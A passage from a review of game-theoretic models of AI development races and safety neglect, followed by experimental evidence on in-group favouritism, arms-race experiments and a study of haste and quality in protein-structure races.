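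The central idea is a hurdle, the cut in hazard that a laboratory demands before it will accept one more month of delay. A racing laboratory that arrives a month sooner gains 0.25 percent because it waits less for its payoff, and about 2.5 percent because its odds of winning the commercial prize improve. That makes 2.75 percent. But slowing down by a month makes only its own system safer, which is a third of the total danger. The full cut would therefore have to be three times as large, about 8.3 percent. In symbols the hurdle is

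$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $N$ is the number of laboratories, $r$ the monthly discount rate, $\pi$ the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain, and $\kappa$ the contest sensitivity, which measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning.

A common rule delays all the laboratories equally, so no laboratory's odds of winning change and the full reduction in hazard counts as a benefit. The safety gain needed to justify a month's delay is then only $r$, or 0.25 percent. Racing laboratories require 33 times as much.

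| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three race, $\kappa$ halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
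| Three race, $\kappa$ doubled | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The figures in the first row are inputs. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. Gan then sets the research share at 50 percent and chooses $\kappa$ so that racing laboratories settle on that share. The model therefore can't be evidence that a race would take 18 months or carry a 75 percent risk.

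The other rows are actual model output. The common rule and the case where speed doesn't affect the prize don't involve $\kappa$, but the races depend on it heavily. Halving or doubling it shifts the takeoff by 15 to 29 months, and nobody has measured $\kappa$. The fitted value implies that a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. That sounds plausible, but so do 1.6 and 6, the multipliers for half and twice the fitted value.

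The 69-month figure also depends on the odd assumption that every laboratory's compute doubles every six months, whatever the laboratory does. A research share of 0.06 percent is practically a halt, and the takeoff finishes at that share only because compute grows to about 2,900 times its starting amount over the 69 months. Investors would be unlikely to pay for such growth in companies that had almost stopped improving their models, and with slower growth the takeoff under the rule would last even longer.

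Gan uses the model to estimate how much of the extra danger comes from the contest for the prize and how much from each laboratory ignoring the harm it does to the others. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39 percent if it is removed second, because the two causes multiply each other's effects. The average is 65 percent. When the assumed risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent and the contest is no longer the main cause.

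If the assumed risk is below about 12 percent, no value of $\kappa$ makes laboratories choose the 50 percent share, because they would go faster than that even with no prize to win. According to the paper, surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier, but the calibration could still fail under quite ordinary views about the danger.

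### The accord as a test

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, described in a later section. The accord provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, so the hurdle stays at 8.3 percent, and Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race.

This forecast was made before anyone could see the result, which is rare in this literature. But it is an easy test for the model, because most people would expect a voluntary agreement that doesn't mention speed to leave speed unchanged. If laboratories carry on as before, that will be little evidence that the model predicts better than common sense.

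The same calculations yield a riskier prediction, that better safety work makes laboratories speed up. Suppose the audits lead every laboratory to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute. Each laboratory is then safer at any given speed, so it goes faster, and capability research rises from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same safety share under a common rule, it would be 4.1 percent. Outsiders could in principle check whether laboratories speed up, and many would not have expected it.

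The size of this effect is less believable. Shares of 25 and 75 percent leave no compute for customers, and so do the 95 percent shares in the table, because the other 5 percent goes to safety. Laboratories in the model can do this because customer revenue doesn't enter their payoffs. Real laboratories have to pay for their chips, so they would reach a limit sooner.

The model also predicts that if only one of the three companies cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the others slow from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. However, when the company holds back only slightly, whether its rivals slow down or speed up depends on the size of the prize, and the baseline prize is exactly at the threshold between the two.

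### A disaster that cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on whether rivals race. Two players each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost $I$ and, with probability $\pi$, gets a safe system worth $V$ (in this model $\pi$ is a probability, not the prize share). Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player $D$. If the second player gets nothing from a safe system, the payoffs are

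$$\text{Leader: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad \text{Follower: } -(1-\pi)D.$$

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Leading is better than following whenever $V$ exceeds $I/\pi$, however large $D$ is.

When $I = 10$, $\pi = 0.8$ and $D = 100$, a player prefers leading to following if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but expects to gain from deploying only if AGI is worth more than 37.5. Between those values, in what Tan calls the suicide region, the player deploys at an expected loss. Raising $D$ to 1,000 leaves the lower limit at 12.5 and raises the upper one to 262.5, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring any player.

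Tan concludes that "warning shots", serious accidents that fall short of killing everyone, will not stop the race. Many people hope that such an accident would frighten governments and companies into cooperating. In Tan's account, they would keep racing even if an accident convinced everyone that $D$ is enormous, because $D$ has already cancelled and the winner still takes everything.

The argument omits one way an accident could discourage racing. It might convince players that the next system is less likely to be safe, which would lower $\pi$, and $\pi$ does not cancel out of the formula. If $\pi$ falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold for racing doubles from 12.5 to 25. Players would still race if the prize is far larger than the cost of deploying, as most people assume it is for AGI.

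More seriously, the comparison leaves out the option that neither player deploys, which gives both zero. If $V$ is 20, the leader expects −14 and the follower −20, so leading is better than following, but a player confident that the other will wait should wait too. This is a stag hunt, and it ends in a race only because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't. Tan states this assumption and gives it as the reason for disagreeing with Abraham and colleagues, in whose model a large enough hazard makes mutual restraint stable. Their players choose before the race begins, while Tan assumes that it is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default.

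Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff, where waiting means survival, so the follower's payoff is about zero instead of $-(1-\pi)D$. With the same numbers, the threshold for striking is 37.5 and rises with $D$, so fear of disaster does restrain players when holding back prevents it.

As evidence, Tan notes that competition between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 just as experts were raising the alarm. It did, but Fudenberg and Koh's model also allows this if the hazard is low or moderate, and anyone would expect it if the people in charge didn't believe the experts. The pauses of 2026, covered in a later section, are a better test because they came after actual incidents.

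In this model, the player who fears disaster most can be the most eager to deploy first. A player that believes its own system would be safer than its rival's has an additional incentive to go first, equal to $D$ times the difference between the two probabilities of disaster. If $D$ is 100 and the player thinks its own system is ten percentage points less likely to cause disaster, that incentive is 10, which equals the whole cost of deploying.

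### How many firms, and who pays for accidents

The number of competitors doesn't affect Tan's result, because the disaster cancels out between every pair of players, but it is central to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). Firms in that model divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and be more dangerous.

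They also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms still race above this number, which resembles the suicide region but results from crowding. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of doom on one side of the critical number and raises it on the other. Someone forecasting the effect of a restriction on chips would therefore need to know which side the industry is on to predict even whether the risk would rise or fall.

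Gan also finds that more laboratories make a race more dangerous, but assumes that each new laboratory brings its own compute instead of taking a share of a fixed total. It is reassuring that the result holds under both assumptions. The effect on each laboratory's haste is less robust. If every added laboratory also adds its own full hazard, the part of the hurdle that comes from the contest peaks at three laboratories and then declines, so each laboratory may slow down while the total risk keeps rising.

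*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies much smaller dangers, and competition looks more benign in that setting. One provider supplies a language model to several businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency running it pays for the mistake. Both the provider and the agencies can spend money on safety training to make such errors rarer.

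Competing businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, whose losses it ignores. The same mechanism produces haste in Gan's model, where a laboratory gains at its rivals' expense by moving faster rather than by being safer.

More competition doesn't necessarily mean more safety. The next table applies Tsoy's formulas to moderately similar products ($\gamma = 0.5$, where 1 means identical) and accident costs that halve when safety training doubles. It covers cases where the businesses do some of the training themselves. The paper assumes at least two businesses, but the formula extends naturally to one, and the table uses the level for one business as its baseline of 100.

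| Businesses | Safety level each chooses | Level that maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 92 | 80 |
| 5 | 76 | 50 |

Competitors do more on safety than a cartel would, and the difference grows with the number of competitors. But each does less than it would if it had no competitors, because it sells less and so has less to protect. This reduction still counts as safety neglect under the definition used for AI races, though it is mild.

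The provider, however, invests more in safety as it gains customers, because its safety work benefits all of them at once. It may still invest too little, since the fees it negotiates return only part of that benefit. Total safety investment therefore falls at first as businesses are added, then rises once there are many. Because the model has only one provider and leaves out catastrophic risk, it has little bearing on a race between laboratories. It is most useful as a reminder that competition can favour safety when the company that causes an accident pays for it.

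### Where the models agree and conflict

The models differ most in how developers respond when they come to see AI as more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard favours pacing. In Gan's, if nothing else changes, a higher hazard makes each month of delay more valuable, so laboratories slow down. In Tan's, a worse disaster does not change what developers do.

The models differ in whether slowing down reduces danger. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down removes some of the danger because its own system accounts for a third of the total. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can also reduce danger by slowing down, because the hazard depends on the most capable firm. In Tan's model, waiting removes no danger because the rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. Observers could check Tan's assumption by recording how soon competitors release an equivalent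 system after one company withholds its own.

The models give conflicting results on the effect of information about rivals, mostly because of differences in timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can't respond to what a rival does next, so learning that a rival is close can tempt them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, and the prospect of a response keeps both of them slow. Tan expects reliable monitoring to have both effects, calming the race while the rival is years away, then setting off a sprint when one side learns that the other is about to deploy. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that, when hostility is high, such knowledge is helpful early in the race but harmful later.

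Openness, unlike information, means sharing the discoveries themselves. Gan calculates that if every laboratory published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula for a leader's safety, $\Delta/e$, sharing that closes the gap $\Delta$ has the opposite effect, leaving the leader no room for caution. The results differ because a laboratory in Armstrong and colleagues' model can still win by skipping precautions after everyone has shared, while under complete and immediate publication it can't. Real laboratories publish late and keep some work private, which restores part of the competition.

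The table lists the main directional predictions, including those from earlier models.

| If this increases | More haste or danger | More care or safety | Assumption behind the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of competitors | Armstrong and colleagues, in most cases; Han and colleagues; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Gan | Tsoy, for total investment once businesses are many | Whether an accident harms everyone or mainly the company responsible, and whether one provider's safety work protects all its customers |
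| Information about rivals | Armstrong and colleagues, when enmity is high and skill counts for a lot; Emery-Xu and colleagues and Tan, late in a race | Fudenberg and Koh; Emery-Xu and colleagues and Tan, early in a race | Whether developers can still respond after a rival speeds up |
| Openness | Armstrong and colleagues' formula, if sharing narrows the lead | Gan, if sharing is complete and immediate | Whether skipping precautions can still win the race |
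| Resources per developer | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, on one side of the critical number of firms | The same model, on the other side; Gan, if a rule reserves the resources for safety | Whether achieving AGI is worth having for the firm, and whether it may spend the extra on speed |
| Perceived risk | Tan, if each side trusts itself more than its rival; otherwise a larger disaster has no effect | Abraham and colleagues; Fudenberg and Koh; Gan | Whether one side's restraint lowers the danger or leads the other to hold back |

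## Experiments on national and group loyalty

Armstrong and colleagues' model requires a number for how much a team minds a rival's success, which nobody has measured for an AI developer. But since about 1970, psychologists and economists have studied how people treat members of their own group and outsiders, and a modeller could put some of their results straight into an equation. Most of this research is about in-group favouritism, which means treating members of one's own group better than outsiders at some personal sacrifice. A model of racing needs a slightly different measure, of how strongly a competitor wants the other side to lose.

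### What a value for hostility would do

Suppose two companies compete for a prize of 100, and each company's chance of winning is its share of their combined spending. Neither gets back what it spends. Suppose also that each company counts the rival's prize as a loss to itself, with weight $f$. If $f$ is 0, it doesn't care what the rival gets. If $f$ is 0.5, seeing the rival win is as bad as losing 50. A company that spends $x$ against a rival's $y$ can expect

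$$100\,\frac{x}{x+y} - 100f\,\frac{y}{x+y} - x.$$

Winning instead of losing is worth $100(1+f)$, and one more unit of spending raises the chance of winning by $y/(x+y)^2$. The company stops adding money when the product of the two equals 1. Since both companies are in the same position, $x = y$, and each spends

$$x = 25(1+f).$$

Each company spends 25 without hostility and 37.5 with $f = 0.5$. If each has a budget of 50 and puts the rest into safety, hostility halves safety spending from 25 to 12.5.

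The effect is this large only because the budget is tight. With a budget of 200, safety spending would fall by about 7 percent, from 175 to 162.5. If investors gave both companies more money as the contest grew fiercer, safety spending might rise.

The result also depends on whether both companies are hostile. If only one has an $f$ of 0.5, it spends 36, and its indifferent rival spends 24, slightly less than before. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, by contrast, a hostile second team forces even a friendly leader to reduce its safety precautions. So a forecaster who had measured hostility perfectly would still have to choose which model to use.

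Enmity depends on both the weight $f$ and how bad a disaster would be, so $f$ and enmity are not on the same scale. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, raising $f$ from 0 to 0.5 raises enmity from 0.10 to 0.15. This raises the risk of disaster from about 10 to 14 percent for two teams with public information and $\mu = 1$.

### Groups that mean almost nothing

In 1971 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues sorted people into groups by their taste in paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. Psychologists call such groups minimal because researchers assign people to them on a trivial basis, the members never meet or talk, and nobody knows who else belongs. Each person then divides points or money between two strangers and gains nothing from the choice. People still tend to give more to the member of their own group.

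Favouritism that costs people nothing is a poor guide to what a company would sacrifice to beat a rival. Chen and Li (2008), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, formed groups using the same painters, but had people play games in which their choices also affected their own earnings. Their analysis covers 24 games and 562 people, mostly students at the University of Michigan. In the main version, group members chatted online about who had painted two more pictures, then divided tokens between other people. When one recipient came from each group, people gave more to the member of their own group, and the gap between the two shares was 32 to 38 percent of the total.

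Chen and Li then estimated a weight $w$ for each situation, assuming that a player values an outcome at $w$ times the partner's payoff plus $1-w$ times the player's own. A player with a negative weight would give up money to make the partner poorer.

| Weight on the partner's payoff | Partner from own group | Partner from other group | No groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is ahead | 0.474 | 0.323 | 0.427 |
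| Player is behind | −0.008 | −0.112 | −0.049 |

By these estimates, a player who is ahead would give up as much as 90 cents to give a dollar to a partner from the same group, and as much as 48 cents for a partner from the other group. A player who is behind would pay about 10 cents to take a dollar away from a partner from the other group. Chen and Li correctly describe the difference between the two weights in the bottom row as a 93 percent decrease in envy, but there was little envy to begin with.

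These weights are averages, and only 39 percent of players in the main version ever treated partners from the two groups differently. The share was 56 percent in a shorter version without the chat or the token exercise, perhaps because the feeling of belonging to a group fades within the hour.

Group membership also changed how people responded to good and bad behaviour. Players were 19 percentage points more likely to reward a kind partner from their own group than one from the other group, and 13 points less likely to punish an unkind one. This could weaken an agreement to go slowly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep going slowly because each expects the other to race after any breach, and that threat is weaker if firms are more forgiving of rivals in their own group. The finding may not generalise, though. Chen and Li note that in an earlier experiment with simple bargaining games,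 people punished unfair offers from their own group more severely.

### How strong is favouritism?

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014), a meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu, combines many experiments of this kind. It reports an overall effect of 0.32, measured as Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual choices. If choices follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision towards an insider is more generous than one towards an outsider 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no favouritism.

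The effect size for favouritism towards one's own group is 0.19 when one person simply divides money and the other can't respond, but 0.42 when each person's result depends on what both of them do. The effect is also stronger when both people know each other's group, and when they choose at the same time instead of taking turns. Much of the favouritism seems to come from expecting fellow group members to return the favour, since a fixed liking for one's own group wouldn't explain this pattern.

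This affects how a model should represent loyalty. In a stag hunt, a developer that trusts domestic rivals more than foreign ones might race only against the foreign ones, even if it doesn't want either group to fail. Increasing $f$ would be the wrong way to model this, because the difference in behaviour comes from trust.

The best evidence on nations comes from *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021), which reports an online prisoner's dilemma run with 18,411 people in December 2018. Participants started each round with ten units of money, each notionally worth two and a half minutes' work at their country's average hourly wage. They could keep the units or give some to a partner, who received double the value. Over twelve rounds, the partner was either a compatriot, a foreigner from one of 16 countries, or a person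 of unstated nationality.

In all 42 countries, people gave more to compatriots, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The overall effect was small ($d$ = 0.22). It ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, and was 0.23 in the United States and 0.38 in China. Most participants played for hypothetical money, so Romano and colleagues randomly chose some people in Brazil, India and Poland to play for real money. Payment made no significant difference to favouritism.

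Before running the experiment, the researchers registered directional hypotheses about where favouritism would be strongest. These drew on theories that relate favouritism to weak rule of law, religion, infectious disease, or how easily people can form new relationships, but none of the theories predicted the differences between countries. Favouritism also did not differ significantly between public and private choices, although one theory implied that people favour compatriots mainly to protect their reputation.

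Favouritism varied about ten times as much between people in the same country as between countries, so we can infer very little about how strongly a laboratory's chief executive favours compatriots from American or Chinese nationality alone. The averages also cover partners from many countries, so the American figure does not measure how Americans feel towards China.

### Favouring friends or wishing rivals harm

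Romano and colleagues conclude that people were favouring compatriots, not trying to harm foreigners, and the meta-analysis supports the same conclusion about groups in general. In a race, this kind of loyalty would reduce spending between domestic rivals without increasing it between international ones. Suppose $f$ is −0.2 between two American companies, because each is slightly pleased when the other does well, and 0 between an American company and a Chinese one. The domestic rivals would each spend 20 on the contest, and the international rivals would each spend 25, the same as purely selfish companies.

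Hostility may still be present, however. Players in Romano and colleagues' game could do nothing worse to a foreigner than give nothing, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the game could hardly reveal a wish to do harm. Chen and Li compared their players with people who had never been put in groups. Pairs from the same group earned only slightly more than those people, a difference that could be due to chance, while pairs from different groups were expected to earn significantly less. In that experiment, dividing people into groups seems to have hurt outsiders more than it helped insiders.

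### Contests between groups

Economists have also studied contests in which groups, not individuals, spend money to win. Abbink, Brandts, Herrmann and Orzen ran an influential one in 2010. *In‐Group Versus Out‐Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict* (Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Sheremeta, 2025) lists it among experiments in which groups spent more than twice the equilibrium amount. The extra spending does not necessarily measure hostility.

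*Identity and Group Conflict* (Chowdhury, Jeon and Ramalingam, 2016) used a very similar design, which shows the problem with that interpretation. Two groups of three compete over 20 rounds. In each round, every member has 60 tokens and can keep them or spend some on the contest. Each member of the winning group gets 40 tokens, even those who spent nothing. In equilibrium, a group of selfish players spends 10 tokens in total.

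Now suppose that players care about their teammates as much as themselves and don't care about the other side. A win is then worth 120 to each player instead of 40, and each group spends 30. But a group also spends 30 if its members don't care about one another and count each of the three rivals' prizes as a loss to themselves of two-thirds its value. A researcher who sees a group spend 30 therefore can't tell whether loyalty or hostility is responsible.

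Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Sheremeta tried to separate the two by removing people from the game. In one version, the opposing group consisted of recorded decisions from earlier participants, whom the researchers had already paid. In another, recorded decisions also replaced the player's teammates. If people overspend because they want their rivals to lose, they should spend less when the rivals can no longer lose anything. The researchers found no overall effect on spending. This is fairly good evidence against hostility as the main cause of overspending, at least for groups formed in a laboratory. People may enjoy winning, or misjudge how much it is worth spending.

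Real identities can have more effect than artificial ones. Chowdhury, Jeon and Ramalingam recruited students in England so that one group in each contest was East Asian and the other white. When they told players this, spending rose and fewer players left the work to their teammates. Giving the groups arbitrary colours had no significant effect. The increase came from women of both races, an awkward result for anyone hoping to apply it to AI companies, whose leaders are mostly men. (Romano and colleagues found national favouritism to be slightly stronger among men.)

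Chen and Li suggest using their estimated weights to make out-of-sample forecasts in new games, and the contest for 100 is a convenient one to try. The winner ends up ahead and the loser behind, so both weights matter. If $S$ is the sum of the two, players with equal budgets who value what they don't spend each spend

$$25 \cdot \frac{1 - S}{1 - S/2}.$$

| Players | Forecast spending |
|---|---|
| Same group | 17.4 |
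| No groups | 19.2 |
| Different groups | 22.1 |
| Purely selfish | 25 |

The forecast level of spending is badly wrong. Under the forecast, people who are generous when ahead should spend less than selfish players, but people in group contests often spend more than twice what a selfish player would. The forecast that arbitrary groups raise spending by about 15 percent is little better. Colour labels produced no significant increase, though an effect of that size might be too small to detect. The games differ in that one has two players and the other has two teams. Even so, preferences measured in one kind of game did not predict behaviour in another, although the participants were students and the stakes were small in both.

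### An arms race between strangers

People can also build up arms against a rival even without group loyalty. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) paired 228 students in Melbourne with anonymous partners for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, both players earned a few dollars from a lottery and could spend one Australian dollar on a "rocket", which the instructions called by the neutral word "token". For AU$1.50, a player with more rockets could strike the other, who then lost all their lottery earnings so far and 90 percent of any later ones. If the two had equally many rockets, a strike inflicted these losses on both.

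Striking costs money and wins nothing, so selfish players who expect each other to be rational should never strike, and should never buy rockets. The table shows what happened.

| Version of the game | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 45% | AU$7.22 |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 10% | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 70% | AU$2.43 |
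| The same, with a chance to trade | 27% | AU$3.27 |

Pairs in the third version spent little on rockets partly because a strike often ended the contest early. In the first version, pairs that stayed at peace spent an average of AU$10.38 each, out of a possible AU$12.

Abbink and colleagues think fear explains these students' spending better than hatred does, because each player worried about what the other might do with a lead. An observer who saw only the spending might easily conclude that they hated one another. In Richardson's equations, these students have a high reaction coefficient and no grievance.

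The experiment also shows how hard it is to predict the effect of changing a race. Abbink and colleagues said they couldn't tell in advance whether a permanent head start would make attacks more or less likely, and game theory predicted no attacks in any version. But attacks were most common with a head start, and 15 of the 21 strikes came when only half a rocket separated the players. Most of the pairs that stayed at peace were at least one and a half rockets apart. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a narrow lead is dangerous, though a strike is deliberate and the harm from neglecting safety is accidental.

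Hiding the rockets made strikes much rarer but did not reduce spending on rockets. If the same held for AI, secrecy might discourage sabotage while leaving laboratories just as eager to build. The chance to trade lowered the strike rate from 70 to 27 percent, presumably because a player who ruined the other also lost a trading partner.

### From students to companies and governments

None of these experiments let players spend money on safety, so they can't show that loyalty or hostility would reduce safety spending. A more direct test would add a shared hazard to the contest and let players reduce it with any money they didn't spend on winning. Researchers could tell randomly chosen players that their rival was foreign or worked for a competing company, then see whether those players spent less on safety than the others. Testing engineers from AI companies would be better still, although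 they would have much less at stake than a company does.

Hostility may also change during a race. In a field experiment published in 1961, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues had two groups of boys compete in a series of contests, during which the groups grew hostile to each other. If AI developers respond the same way, $f$ is partly a result of the race, and a value measured before the race would be too low by the time it mattered most.

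An organisation might not act on its members' feelings. A researcher who dislikes a rival company can't set their own company's safety budget, and an executive who can set it must also satisfy a board and investors. Employees of AI companies often hold shares in their employer, so if they work harder to beat a rival, they may be protecting their savings. An outsider would have trouble telling this motive apart from loyalty.

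With governments, the main difficulty is separating hostility from fear of the consequences of losing. If the prize in the contest is worth 150 and $f$ is 0, each side spends 37.5, the same as with a prize of 100 and an $f$ of 0.5. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world will spend heavily even if it bears the other side no ill will, so $f$ can't be inferred from spending alone. The distinction still matters for a forecast because a credible promise not to abuse victory would reassure a frightened government but do much less to satisfy a hostile one.

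### What people say about the race

Public statements are another possible measure of rivalry, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect many from the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission on China advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The government's AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory imperative. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do.

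Most of these statements are about what would happen if the other side won. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction, people who argue for racing assume that AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, so a nation's security depends on who gets it first. In the contest model, this is a claim about the size of the prize. Someone who believed it would want to race regardless of how they felt about China, so we can't infer from the speeches how hostile the speakers are.

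Some of the speakers also have something to gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has argued against certain regulations, including rules on the use of copyrighted material, because they would hurt the United States in its race with China. This view may be sincere, but a company that wanted fewer rules for commercial reasons would have every incentive to say the same thing. Amodei has urged democracies to develop advanced AI first and, in September 2026, called on companies to pace frontier development. A forecaster could predict opposite behaviour from Anthropic depending on which of these statements they believed.

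Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. A speech about racing could have the same effect if rivals believe it, whatever the speaker's motives.

Evidence from employees is equally mixed. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The staff were threatening to abandon the company itself, and many had shares whose value depended on the outcome, so the letter is ambiguous evidence of loyalty. *Pacing the Frontier*, an employee letter of July 2026, called instead for restraint across firms.

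The two letters are less contradictory than they look. In the contest with $f = 0.5$, both companies spend 37.5, and each wins half the time, just as it would if both spent 10. Employees who badly want their own company to win can therefore still favour a limit that applies to everyone. Loyalty makes them less willing to slow down alone, so a forecaster predicting whether they would support slowing down has to consider whether their rivals would slow down too.

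## Protein structure races, where haste and quality were both measured

The experiments on loyalty mostly involved small sums of money, and none measured safety work. Scientists who race to publish have careers at stake, and in structural biology a public archive scores the quality of their results. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tests whether competition makes researchers in this field hurry and whether their work suffers. This is probably the closest measured parallel to safety neglect, though a badly solved protein structure is not dangerous in the way a badly tested AI system might be.

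### Why proteins suit the question

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing crystals of a protein, firing X-rays at them and fitting a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. A team in a hurry can settle for poor crystals or stop adjusting its model early.

Journals require teams to deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a worldwide archive. Its records show when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the structure. The time between the two is a measure of haste, though it leaves out the slow work of growing crystals.

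The archive also calculates or checks three quality scores: how fine a detail the X-ray data can resolve, how well the model fits data that the team set aside, and how many of the model's angles are physically implausible. Hill and Stein combine these into one index. Researchers can't inflate the scores by describing their work differently. In 2014 the archive ran the same checks on every older structure.

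Hill and Stein identify races using the archive's groups of near-identical proteins. They count a race when a second team deposited its structure before the first team's became public. About 8 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories were in such a race.

They also needed to measure how valuable a project looked before anyone had finished it, so they predicted each structure's citations over three years from facts known in advance, such as the organism, the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions explain only about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank, but that is enough to separate promising proteins from obscure ones. The main sample has 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind.

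### Why valuable projects get less time

In the model, two scientists may be working on the same project, and neither can see the other's progress. Each decides how long to work, $m$, before publishing. The project has potential $P$, and its quality $Q(m)$ rises with $m$ towards a maximum of 1. The first to publish receives $w$ times $PQ(m)$, and the second receives a smaller multiple, $v$.

Let $g$ be the probability that a rival exists, and suppose a rival is equally likely to have started at any time up to $\Delta$ years before or after. Let $r$ be the yearly rate at which future credit loses value. With these assumptions, each scientist stops working when

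$$\frac{Q'(m)}{Q(m)} = r + \frac{g}{2\Delta}\cdot\frac{w-v}{(1-g/2)\,w+(g/2)\,v}.$$

The left side is the proportional gain in quality from waiting a little longer. The right side is the loss from waiting, which includes both the delay itself and the added risk of coming second. The scientist stops sooner when a rival is more likely, when the rival is closer, or when the gap between first and second place is bigger.

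Potential does not appear in the formula, because poor work loses the scientist the same fraction of a large prize as of a small one. Potential matters only because valuable projects attract more people, which raises $g$. If every serious AI developer has already joined the race, a larger prize would not make them hurry more in this model, whereas a larger commercial prize does in Gan's model of three laboratories.

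### What the archive shows

Hill and Stein compare high-potential structures, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with low-potential ones at the 10th. The high-potential structures were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, from a base rate of about 6 percent. The next table shows how the two groups differ in time and quality, calculated from their regression results. Quality is in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores vary.

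| Comparison | Time from X-ray data to deposit | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratories | 2.4 months shorter | 0.67 lower |
| The same, allowing for the protein's size | 2.3 months shorter | 0.61 lower |
| Projects led by the same researcher | 1.5 months shorter (could be chance) | 0.49 lower |
| Structural genomics groups | 1.8 months longer | 0.26 lower |
| Ordinary laboratories relative to structural genomics groups | 4.3 months shorter | 0.39 lower |

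In the third row, the same person does worse work on famous proteins than on others, which is evidence that the gap in quality isn't simply due to careless researchers choosing famous proteins. These differences can affect later research such as drug design, which generally needs a resolution of 2.5 angstroms (ten-billionths of a metre) or finer. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories are coarser than that.

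The model predicted the direction of these effects but not their size. The direction was not very surprising, since structural biologists had reported in 2007 that structures published in the leading general journals tended to be of lower quality.

Structures that ended up in a race were no worse than others. The difference in quality was 0.02 standard deviations, easily small enough to be chance, although the racing teams finished about five months sooner. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because researchers respond to the competition they fear, and in a secretive field they usually can't see whether they have rivals. Even among the most promising proteins, only a little over 10 percent were in a detected race, so whether a particular protein was in one depended largely on luck.

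Hill and Stein therefore estimate the effect of the threat indirectly, using the fact that human proteins attract more competition than those of other species. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and the corresponding loss of quality was about 0.2 standard deviations. The estimate is valid only if nothing else about human proteins lowers the quality of their structures. Human proteins are, if anything, slightly simpler on average, which supports this assumption, but it is hard to prove.

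### Groups that care less about being first

The most obvious alternative explanation is that important proteins are harder to solve. Structural genomics groups offer a way to check this, because they have much less reason to care about being first. They are publicly funded consortia that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and only 19 percent of their structures led to a published paper, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories.

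Quality falls much less with potential in the structural genomics groups than in other laboratories, though it should fall equally steeply in both if difficulty were the whole explanation. The structural genomics groups also spend more time on important proteins than on obscure ones, while other laboratories spend less. On obscure proteins, the two kinds of group do about equally good work.

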